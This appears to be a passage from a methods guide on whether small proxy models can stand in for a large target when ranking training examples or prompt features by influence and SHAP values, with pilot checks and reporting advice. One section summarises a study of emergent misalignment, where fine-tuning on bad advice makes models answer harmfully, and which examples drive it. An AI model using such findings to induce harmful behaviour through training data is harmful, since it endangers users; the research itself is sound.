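Khaddaj and colleagues first compared whole datasets. They trained language models on each of ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific articles and text chosen by selection algorithms. The target had 760 million parameters, and the proxies ranged from 40 million up to the target's size. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the training datasets that gave a proxy a low loss also gave the target a low loss.

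For a proxy with 57 million parameters and 175 times less training compute than the target, they found:

| Test set | R² between small and large models' losses |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (text from many sources) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (questions about a supplied text) | 0.65 |

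An appendix to *Small-to-Large Generalization* gives this proxy's size as 80 million parameters and the compute gap as 85 times, so the exact scale is uncertain. Agreement generally improved as the proxy's size approached the target's. The smallest proxy, which used 370 times less compute than the target, agreed closely with it on four test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

On HellaSwag and COPA (a test of cause and effect), some proxies' losses tracked the target's even though the proxies were no more accurate than random guessing. Khaddaj and colleagues also looked at test questions one at a time, which showed some disagreement that the averages had hidden. The correlation was high for the great majority of HellaSwag questions but weaker for SQuAD.

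These comparisons are easy in one respect, because a model trained on computer documentation and one trained on books will differ a lot at any size. The appendix describes a finer test with image classifiers, in which the researchers removed at most 10% of the training images in most conditions. For four test images, the confidence of a narrow network and a much wider one still rose and fell together.

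Learning rate, as well as proxy size, affects agreement. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared small and large models' rankings of data recipes, or ways of assembling a training set. Spearman's ρ was below 0.75 for three small models with standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three with lower ones.

### Scores for individual training examples

Khaddaj and colleagues then scored individual training images using networks of many widths. They tested how well each network's scores predicted the losses of the largest network after it was retrained on random subsets of the data, measured by Spearman's ρ between predicted and actual losses. On ImageNet, ρ was about 0.21 at best and no lower than 0.19 for proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest network. On CIFAR-10, ρ fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller.

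The proxy's scores may still differ from the target's despite such a small drop. If two sets of predictions correlate with the same outcome at 0.21 and 0.19, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.92 to almost 1. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low values to the limits of current scoring methods and to randomness in training. They also show some overlap between the rankings themselves. For a photograph of a great white shark, the highest-scoring images were other great whites and the lowest-scoring were tiger sharks in networks of three widths, and many of the images were the same across widths.

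The researchers also used language models to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter target. The target performed much better when trained on data chosen by any of the proxies, the smallest with 125 million parameters, than when trained on random data. The benefit began to shrink once the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the target's. They estimated that scoring all 80 million candidate examples with the smallest proxy took about a sixth of the compute needed with the target.

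### Removing the most and least influential examples

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested influence rankings on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers wanted to know which pieces of advice contributed most to this effect. They used three datasets, on cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples each.

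After training on the career advice, OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The gap between these last two rates, here about 15 percentage points, measures how useful a ranking is. To test a proxy, Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples with one model and used that ranking to filter the training data of another.

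For OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the target's own ranking generally produced the largest gap. Rankings from other models usually produced a smaller gap but were still informative. Models from the target's own family had no clear advantage, and a model from another family sometimes did as well or better.

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the researchers report which target each model's scores worked best on, other than itself:

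| Model that supplied the scores | Target on which they worked best |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3B |
| 3B | 7B |
| 7B | 3B |
| 14B | 7B |

Transfer did not improve steadily as the source model got larger. The 14B model's scores worked best on the 7B target, but even there they produced only about half the gap that the 7B model's own scores did. Transfer was also asymmetric, in that scores from model A could work well on model B while scores from B worked less well on A. The Qwen 3 family showed the same two patterns.

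Spearman's ρ and top-K overlap are the same in both directions, so how closely the two rankings agree cannot explain the asymmetry. One possible cause is that some targets respond more strongly to filtering. Suppose model A's own ranking produces a gap of 20 points on A, model B's own ranking produces a gap of 4 points on B, and each model's ranking recovers half of the other's gap. B's ranking then produces a gap of 10 points on A, while A's produces a gap of 2 points on B. Dividing each gap by the gap that the target's own ranking produces would remove this difference. Some asymmetry might remain if one model's scores are noisier.

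Paulo and colleagues also compared the rankings directly. On the car advice, most pairs of models had a Spearman's ρ between 0.3 and 0.6, while on the career and education advice some pairs had a negative ρ. Copies of the same model with different seeds had a ρ of 0.75 to 0.85, so changing the model altered the ranking much more than changing the seed did.

Some of the transfer between models may reflect obvious features of the advice. The most influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, though the correlation was only moderate. For comparison, the researchers ranked examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. For most models, this ranking produced a smaller gap than the target model's own influence scores did.

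### One small model's ranking on three larger ones

A proxy's ranking can work better than the target's own. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning affects how often a model declines unanswerable questions in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They ranked 64,000 training examples separately with OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B, then took the top and bottom 1,600 from each ranking. The top examples should make the model decline unanswerable questions more often, and the bottom examples less often.

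The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The corresponding Jaccard coefficients are about 0.26 and 0.33. Gemma's ranking partly reversed the others. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of its bottom examples were among the top examples of each of the other models, at least five times the chance level. A ranking by absolute size would count these examples as agreement, even though they were at opposite ends of the models' rankings.

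Luo and colleagues then used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models. They kept each chosen question but replaced its answer, either with a statement that the model couldn't answer or with a willing reply. OLMo2-1B's ranking sometimes had a stronger effect than the target's own ranking and sometimes a weaker one, depending on the target, which end of the ranking the examples came from, and the stage of training. It generally had a much larger effect than choosing examples at random.

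This test is lenient because a small model's ranking only has to identify examples relevant to the behavior, not the direction of their influence. Replacing answers with refusals made models decline more often whether the examples came from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Influence scores are designed to predict the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, not of rewriting it, so the target model's own ranking isn't necessarily the best guide to which answers to rewrite.

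When Luo and colleagues deleted the chosen examples or doubled their weight, even the target model's own ranking did not reliably beat random selection. Paulo and colleagues did change misalignment rates by removing examples, but they removed 20% of a narrow dataset made up entirely of bad advice, while Luo and colleagues removed at most 5% of a general one. This may explain the seemingly conflicting results, but neither paper tests it.

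### Building a proxy to preserve influence

If the target's weights are available, researchers can build a proxy from them. Chen and colleagues replace each large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. Standard compression chooses the smaller matrices to minimize the total squared change in the weights, but their method gives more importance to changes that affect the loss, using the inputs and gradients that each layer typically receives. They then train the proxy to match the target's gradients and outputs more closely.

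In a test on a small artificial network, the influence ranking moved away from the original's well before the loss changed much as compression increased, so ordinary compression may not be enough to preserve the ranking. The researchers' method preserved it better at a similar loss. They also prove a bound on the average change in influence scores when one layer changes slightly. Like the bound by Lin and colleagues on SHAP values, it doesn't cover the order of the scores.

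In a test on Qwen3-4B, a 1.5B proxy built this way selected better fine-tuning data than the slightly larger, separately trained Qwen3-1.7B. Deriving a proxy from its target can therefore matter more than a small difference in size.

### What carries over to SHAP rankings

The main lesson for SHAP is that a proxy's ranking can be useful for selection even if its order differs from the target's. This could also hold for shortening a prompt, but ranking errors matter less in a large training set. Among 5,900 pieces of bad advice, many are near substitutes, so removing the wrong one may have almost the same effect as removing the right one. A prompt may contain only one sentence with the answer, and a ranking that misses that sentence is useless for shortening the prompt.

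The model closest in size to the target is also not always the best proxy, which fits the SHAP results of Rai and colleagues for BERT on language inference.

The correlations and gaps themselves don't carry over to SHAP rankings. Most of the influence scores here estimate the effect of a small change to the full training set, so they are closer to leave-one-out scores than to SHAP values. Paulo et al. and Luo et al. also ranked examples by their effect on a behavior across many questions, which provides little evidence about rankings for a single input.

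SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, but gradient-based influence scores also depend on its weights. Two models can therefore have similar SHAP rankings for the words in a review even when their influence scores rank the training examples differently.

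## What to check before relying on a proxy

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the fewest queries to the target model, so that a researcher can reject a bad proxy before running many queries.

### State the claim and match the models

A testable claim specifies whether the ranking covers one input or a whole dataset, whether it uses signed or absolute values, and which part of the ranking matters. An example is "For a single prompt, the proxy's top six sentences by absolute SHAP value include the target's top three." The researcher should also decide how often the claim has to be true before seeing the results, because it is tempting to lower the threshold afterward.

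Both models need the same features, masking rule, scored output and scale (probability or log-odds). The researcher can check for a mismatch with little compute by running the proxy twice, once through the code that will score the target and once through the code that will score the proxy. The two rankings should differ only by estimation error. If they differ by more, the setup is creating disagreement, and the researcher has to fix it before interpreting any later result. For a closed target that returns only text, for instance, the fix is to score both models by text similarity.

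### Compare outputs on masked inputs

Suppose a researcher wants to rank the 12 sentences in each prompt. A good first test covers the empty prompt, the complete prompt, the 12 prompts with only one sentence, and the 12 with one sentence missing. These are only 26 of the 4,096 possible masks, but they strongly affect the ranking. In the pairwise formula for the order of two sentences, the outputs for each sentence alone and for the prompt without each carry 2/11 (18%) of the weight.

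Shifting or rescaling the proxy's outputs doesn't change its ranking, so the researcher should fit a straight line from the proxy's outputs to the target's and look at the remaining errors separately for nearly empty and nearly complete prompts. A negative slope may mean the code is scoring opposite labels on the two models.

If the errors are large mainly on nearly empty prompts, another masking rule may help, such as replacing sentences with neutral text instead of deleting them. If they are large everywhere, the researcher should try another proxy. Small errors are a good sign for the proxy's ranking, but sentences with similar SHAP values may still rank in a different order on the target model.

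### Rank the features in a random pilot sample

The most direct check is to compute the target's own SHAP values for a sample of inputs and compare the two models' rankings. The sample should be random, since the rankings may agree more closely on prompts that the researcher picked for being short or clear.

If the agreement is no better than chance, the proxy is useless for that claim. If the noise ceiling is low, the estimates are too noisy to judge the proxy, and the researcher needs more masks per prompt. The researcher should also try a trivial baseline, such as ranking sentences by their position. If the baseline agrees with the target as well as the proxy does, there is no reason to use the proxy.

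Comparing a proxy with a random baseline can change how good its results look. Liu and colleagues removed worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts, starting with the lowest-ranked, for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. On average over eight tests, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own Kernel SHAP rankings and 55% using rankings from a small Qwen 2.5 proxy, or about 92% as many. But they could remove 46% by choosing examples at random, so the proxy's gain over random removal was only about two thirds of the gain from GPT-4o's own rankings.

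Researchers can test several proxies on one pilot, because they need to compute the target's values only once. But the best score is then likely to be too high. If five proxies are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.04, the top proxy's score will be about 0.05 above its true value on average. Testing that proxy on new prompts removes this bias.

### Delete the top-ranked features

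Another check is to delete the proxy's top-ranked features from the input and measure how much the target's output changes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use a version called AOPC (area over the perturbation curve):

AOPCₖ = average of [ p(y | x) − p(y | x⁽ᵏ⁾) ].

Here p(y | x) is the target model's probability of answer y for the full text x, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the text without its k highest-ranked words. The average is over all test inputs. Words should be ranked by signed SHAP value, because deleting a word with a negative value tends to raise the probability.

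The score for a proxy's ranking needs to be compared with the score for the target's own ranking. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested explanations of GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. Rankings from a proxy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had an AOPC of 0 even when the researchers deleted the top 100 words. LIME rankings computed directly on the targets also scored 0, so the proxy's score does not by itself show that it was a poor match. The researchers blame the length of the documents, which spreads the available masks over thousands of irrelevant words.

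Deletion doesn't test the order of features within the deleted set. In the invented film review, the proxy swaps the target's top two words, "funny" and "moving". If each word contributes the same amount in every context, deleting the top-ranked word lowers the target's probability by 0.24 with the target's ranking and by 0.18 with the proxy's. Deleting the top two lowers it by 0.42 with either ranking.

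The test also has to match the claim. A researcher who wants to shorten prompts should delete the lowest-ranked examples and check that the target's output barely changes.

### Repeat by task and subgroup

A proxy that passes on one task can fail on another, as BERT-Tiny's results on inference and paraphrase suggest. Results may also vary with the language or length of the text. It also helps to check inputs that both models get right separately from inputs that only the target gets right, since a proxy's mistake may reverse the signs of its attributions.

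Each subgroup needs enough prompts for its own estimate of how well the proxy's SHAP rankings match the target's. If Spearman's ρ between the two rankings has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, the 95% interval for its average is about ±0.08 with 40 prompts and ±0.18 with ten. If the proxy fails in one subgroup, the researcher can compute SHAP on the target model for that subgroup and claim only that the proxy works for the others.

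### A pilot with 40 prompts

In this invented example, a researcher has 400 prompts of 12 sentences each and wants to know which sentences matter most to a closed model. Running Kernel SHAP on the target with 256 masks per prompt would take 102,400 target calls. The researcher instead runs it on 40 randomly chosen prompts, which takes 10,240 calls.

The proxy runs on all 400 prompts, which costs about as much as another 2,900 target calls at the GPT-4o and Qwen 7B prices quoted earlier. For the 40 pilot prompts, it runs on both the target's masks, to compare outputs, and a new set of masks, to keep the errors independent when comparing rankings.

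The researcher estimates the target's reliability without further calls by splitting its 256 masks into halves and computing SHAP values from each. The two sets of values correlate at 0.74, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.85 for all 256 masks. The proxy's reliability is 0.90.

Spearman's ρ between the two models' rankings averages 0.62. The noise ceiling is √(0.85 × 0.90), or about 0.87, so the corrected ρ is 0.62 / 0.87, or about 0.71. Random rankings would average 0, and ranking the sentences by position gives 0.35, so the proxy provides information that position doesn't.

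With a standard deviation of 0.25 across the 40 prompts, the 95% interval for the measured ρ is 0.54 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by the ceiling gives 0.62 to 0.80, but this interval is too narrow because the reliabilities used to calculate the ceiling are also estimates. A better method is to resample the prompts with replacement many times and recompute ρ and both reliabilities each time. The researcher should also report the uncorrected ρ of 0.62.

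### What the pilot supports

Even a true ρ of 0.71 leaves many pairs in the wrong order. If both models' SHAP values are roughly normally distributed, about 15 of the 66 pairs of sentences in a typical prompt will be reversed. Since ρ doesn't show where in the ranking these reversals occur, the researcher also tests the specific claims:

| Claim | Prompts where it is true | 95% interval | Chance level |
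|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy's top six include the target's top three | 36 of 40 (90%) | 77% to 96% | 9% |
| The proxy has the same top three in the same order | 9 of 40 (23%) | 12% to 38% | 0.1% |

These results may support using the proxy to make a shortlist. The proxy does far better than chance, but its exact order would be wrong for most prompts, so the results don't support claims about exact order.

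A proxy may sometimes fail to match the target's exact feature order because the target's own ranking is noisy. The researcher has to show that this ranking is stable before making any claim about exact order. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests two procedures, StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP, that keep sampling until the order of the top K features is statistically settled. In one example, StableSHAP needed only its initial 100 samples for the top feature, which was far ahead of the rest. Features with similar values need more samples.

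The success rate a proxy needs depends on how its rankings will be used. A shortlist that works for 90% of prompts may be good enough for deciding which sentences a person should read, but not for telling applicants why a bank rejected them. If the researcher had required a success rate of at least 85%, this pilot would be inconclusive, because the interval extends down to 77%. Halving the interval's width would take about 160 pilot prompts and 40,960 target calls, which would use up much of the saving.

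### Shortlist on the proxy, rescore on the target

If the proxy is good enough to shortlist features, you can use the target to rank the shortlist. Focus-LIME uses the proxy to rank a document's paragraphs, keeps the highest-ranked, splits them into sentences and repeats the process. It then runs LIME on the target for only the words in the remaining passages, leaving the rest of the document in place.

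Using the proxy to narrow the set of words raised GPT-4o's average AOPC on the legal contracts from 0 to 0.481. Using GPT-4o for both stages gave 0.489, so the proxy reduced the number of target queries with almost no loss in AOPC. The benefit was smaller for film reviews averaging 228 words, where narrowing the set improved AOPC by 11.4% on average. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best-scoring set of words along the way.

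Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used the same idea in AttriBoT, but deleted the low-ranked sentences before rescoring the rest. By their formula, shortlisting ten of 41 sentences with an 8B proxy and rescoring them on a 70B target takes about a sixth of the computation needed to score all 41 on the target. Scoring all 41 on the proxy alone takes about a ninth.

Keeping or deleting the features that are not on the shortlist can change the scores of those that are. In the invented "not bad" example, suppose only "bad" is on the shortlist. If "not" stays in the text, adding "bad" raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.70, so its score is +0.30. If "not" is deleted, adding "bad" lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.10, so its score is −0.40. Neither score is the SHAP value of "bad" for the full prompt, which was −0.05, and a paper should state whether it kept or deleted the other features.

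With six sentences on the shortlist, running the target on all 64 combinations for each of the remaining 360 prompts takes 23,040 calls. This rescoring can't recover an important sentence that the proxy left off the shortlist. A partial safeguard is to remove the six unlisted sentences one at a time from the complete prompt and look for large changes, which takes six more calls per prompt.

### Correct the proxy's values

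SHAP values are linear in the model, so a researcher can correct the proxy's values by adding the SHAP values of the difference between the two models (target minus proxy). In the film review, the proxy's values are +0.20 for "funny" and +0.25 for "moving". If the differences estimated from a sample of masks are about +0.03 and −0.06, the corrected values are +0.23 and +0.19. These still differ slightly from the target's values, but the two words are now in the right order.

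Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, use a more general formula:

corrected value = target's estimate − c × (proxy's estimate − proxy's exact value).

Both estimates must use the same masks, so that an unlucky sample affects both in the same way. Setting c = 1 gives the simple correction above. If the two estimates have a correlation of r over repeated samples, the best choice of c reduces the variance to 1 − r² times its original value. With r = 0.9, 19% of the variance remains, and about 49 masks give the same precision as 256 without the correction. With r = 0.5, 75% remains, and the researcher still needs 192 masks.

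This r is the correlation between the two models' sampling errors, so it can be low even if their rankings agree closely. Kernel SHAP is exact when every feature contributes the same amount in every context, so its errors come from interactions between features. The correction therefore helps most when the two models have similar interactions. Goldwasser and Hooker reduced the variance by as much as 90%, but they used tabular data, and their second model was a simple mathematical approximation of the target. A separately trained language model may match the target less well.

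The proxy's values also have to be precise. Running all 4,096 masks on the proxy costs about as much as 115 target calls per prompt at the earlier prices, so a large sample of masks may be better. The target still has to run on every prompt, because a correction estimated for one text doesn't apply to another.

### Fit a surrogate to the target

Instead of a separate small model, a researcher can use a surrogate fitted to the target's own outputs, which can match the target much more closely. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, studied a neural network that assigned diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They trained one set of linear models on the network's predictions and another on the true codes. On new summaries, Spearman's ρ with the network's predictions was 0.498 for the first set and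 0.036 for the second. The comparison covers predictions, not attributions, and the first set also trained on probabilities, which contain more information than yes-or-no codes.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits a surrogate to a single input. (Despite its name, it doesn't use a proxy model in the sense used here.) The method masks random parts of the text, runs the target on each version, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Trees can represent interactions, such as "not" reversing the effect of "bad", and the researcher can calculate SHAP values from them without running the target again. ProxySPEX predicted the target models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate did. It needed a tenth of the calls that an earlier method, SPEX, used to produce equally faithful explanations.

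The researchers used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks for n features. For 12 sentences, that is 86 to 344 masks, so the method may need more than the 256 masks used in the pilot. It suits long inputs better, because an exact calculation would be impossible for 100 sentences, while this method takes about 1,300 to 5,300 calls.

Good predictions on random masks don't guarantee good SHAP values. Most random masks of 12 sentences keep about half of them. Only 0.6% keep one or 11, but inputs of those sizes carry 18% of the weight when comparing the SHAP values of any two sentences. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX returns the values of the fitted trees, so any systematic error in the trees remains in the results.

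In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) reduce this error by adding an estimate of the difference between the target and the trees. They fit the trees on some masks and estimate the difference on others, because trees have artificially small errors on the masks they were trained on. A separately trained proxy doesn't have this problem, because it wasn't fitted to the target's outputs.

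On eight tabular datasets, with 40 calls per feature, the average squared error of their method was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. With few calls, it did worse than Kernel SHAP, whereas ProxySPEX did better than Kernel SHAP at up to about five calls per feature. Thies and colleagues confirm that the correction reliably improves the values of single features, but it can worsen estimates of interactions between features. They recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

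### Fall back to the target when the models disagree

A simple safeguard is to run both models on each complete input and use the proxy's explanation only if their predictions match. Liu and colleagues combine this with a screening test for each task, which checks whether the proxy's explanations predict the target's outputs at least 90% as well as the target's own explanations do. When the test approved a proxy, it was right about 99% of the time. However, it doesn't compare rankings, so an explanation with the wrong top word can still pass.

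The cost depends on how often the proxy and target disagree. For GPT-4o, the approved proxies cut the cost of Kernel SHAP by an average factor of 8.9 on film-review sentiment but only 3.4 on multiple-choice exam questions, probably because small models get more of the exam questions wrong. In the 400-prompt example, if the models disagree on 10% of the remaining prompts, full explanations for 36 of them have to be computed on the target.

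The total target calls for all 400 prompts, including the pilot, are then:

| Approach | Target calls per remaining prompt | Total target calls |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 0 | 10,240 |
| Fallback, 10% disagreement | 1 if the models agree, 256 if not | 19,780 |
| Corrected proxy values, r = 0.9 | 49 | 27,880 |
| Six-sentence shortlist | 64 | 33,280 |
| ProxySPEX | 86 to 344 | 41,200 to 134,080 |
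| Kernel SHAP on the target | 256 | 102,400 |

Falling back to the target model when the two models' predictions differ takes the least compute of the remedies here, but it keeps the proxy's ranking whenever the predictions match. It therefore can't make a proxy that is good for shortlisting features reliable for their exact order.

Researchers may also be able to make fewer target calls without using a proxy. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses each new mask based on how much it is likely to reveal about the SHAP values, given the outputs so far. This improved accuracy when the number of calls was small, but choosing the masks took a lot of computation. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) is a faster version that outperforms methods that choose all their masks in advance, when a single call takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls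 are enough.

### When nobody can query the target

Sometimes a researcher has only saved prompts and answers from the target, because the company has withdrawn it or its terms rule out the necessary queries. The proxy can still score the target's saved answer. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses a smaller open model in this way to explain a fixed output from a closed one. The resulting attributions show which parts of the prompt make that answer more likely under the open model, but not whether the same parts led the closed model to write it.

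Saved answers allow only weak checks. The researcher can test whether the two models give the same answers to complete prompts, but models that agree on these can still have different SHAP rankings. If the records include pairs of prompts that differ by one sentence, the researcher can also make a few actual comparisons on partly masked inputs.

Repeating the analysis on several proxies from different model families shows which results depend on the choice of proxy. Even if all the proxies give the same ordering, it is still only a hypothesis about the target. The researcher can also run a full pilot with a large open model in place of the closed target. A successful pilot shows that the method can work for a similar pair of models, but it doesn't establish that the method works for the closed target.

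A paper can then make claims about the proxy and offer the target as a question for later work. The wording should change with the evidence:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| No target queries | "Sentence 4 had the largest SHAP value in Qwen 7B. We could not test whether this holds for GPT-4o." |
| A pilot on the target | "In 36 of 40 random prompts, Qwen 7B's top six sentences included GPT-4o's top three." |
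| The target rescored a shortlist | "GPT-4o ranked sentence 4 highest among six sentences that Qwen 7B selected." |

A claim such as "GPT-4o relied most on sentence 4" requires SHAP values computed on GPT-4o itself. Adding "as approximated by Qwen 7B" doesn't support the claim if nobody has measured how closely Qwen 7B's SHAP rankings match GPT-4o's.

### What a paper should report

- The exact versions of both models, and whether the proxy was trained separately, derived from the target or fitted to its outputs.
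- The claim about the ranking, and the pass mark chosen before the pilot.
- The features, masking rule, scored output and scale, with any differences between the models.
- How the researchers chose the pilot inputs, and how many masks they ran on each model.
- Agreement on the measure that fits the claim, with an interval, the spread across inputs, the chance level and a trivial baseline.
- The reliability of both sets of SHAP values, and the agreement before and after correcting for noise.
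- The effect on the target of deleting the proxy's top features, compared with deleting the target's own top features and random ones.
- Results for each task and subgroup, including the failures and any proxies the researchers tried and rejected.
- The total number of target calls, including the pilot and any fallback.
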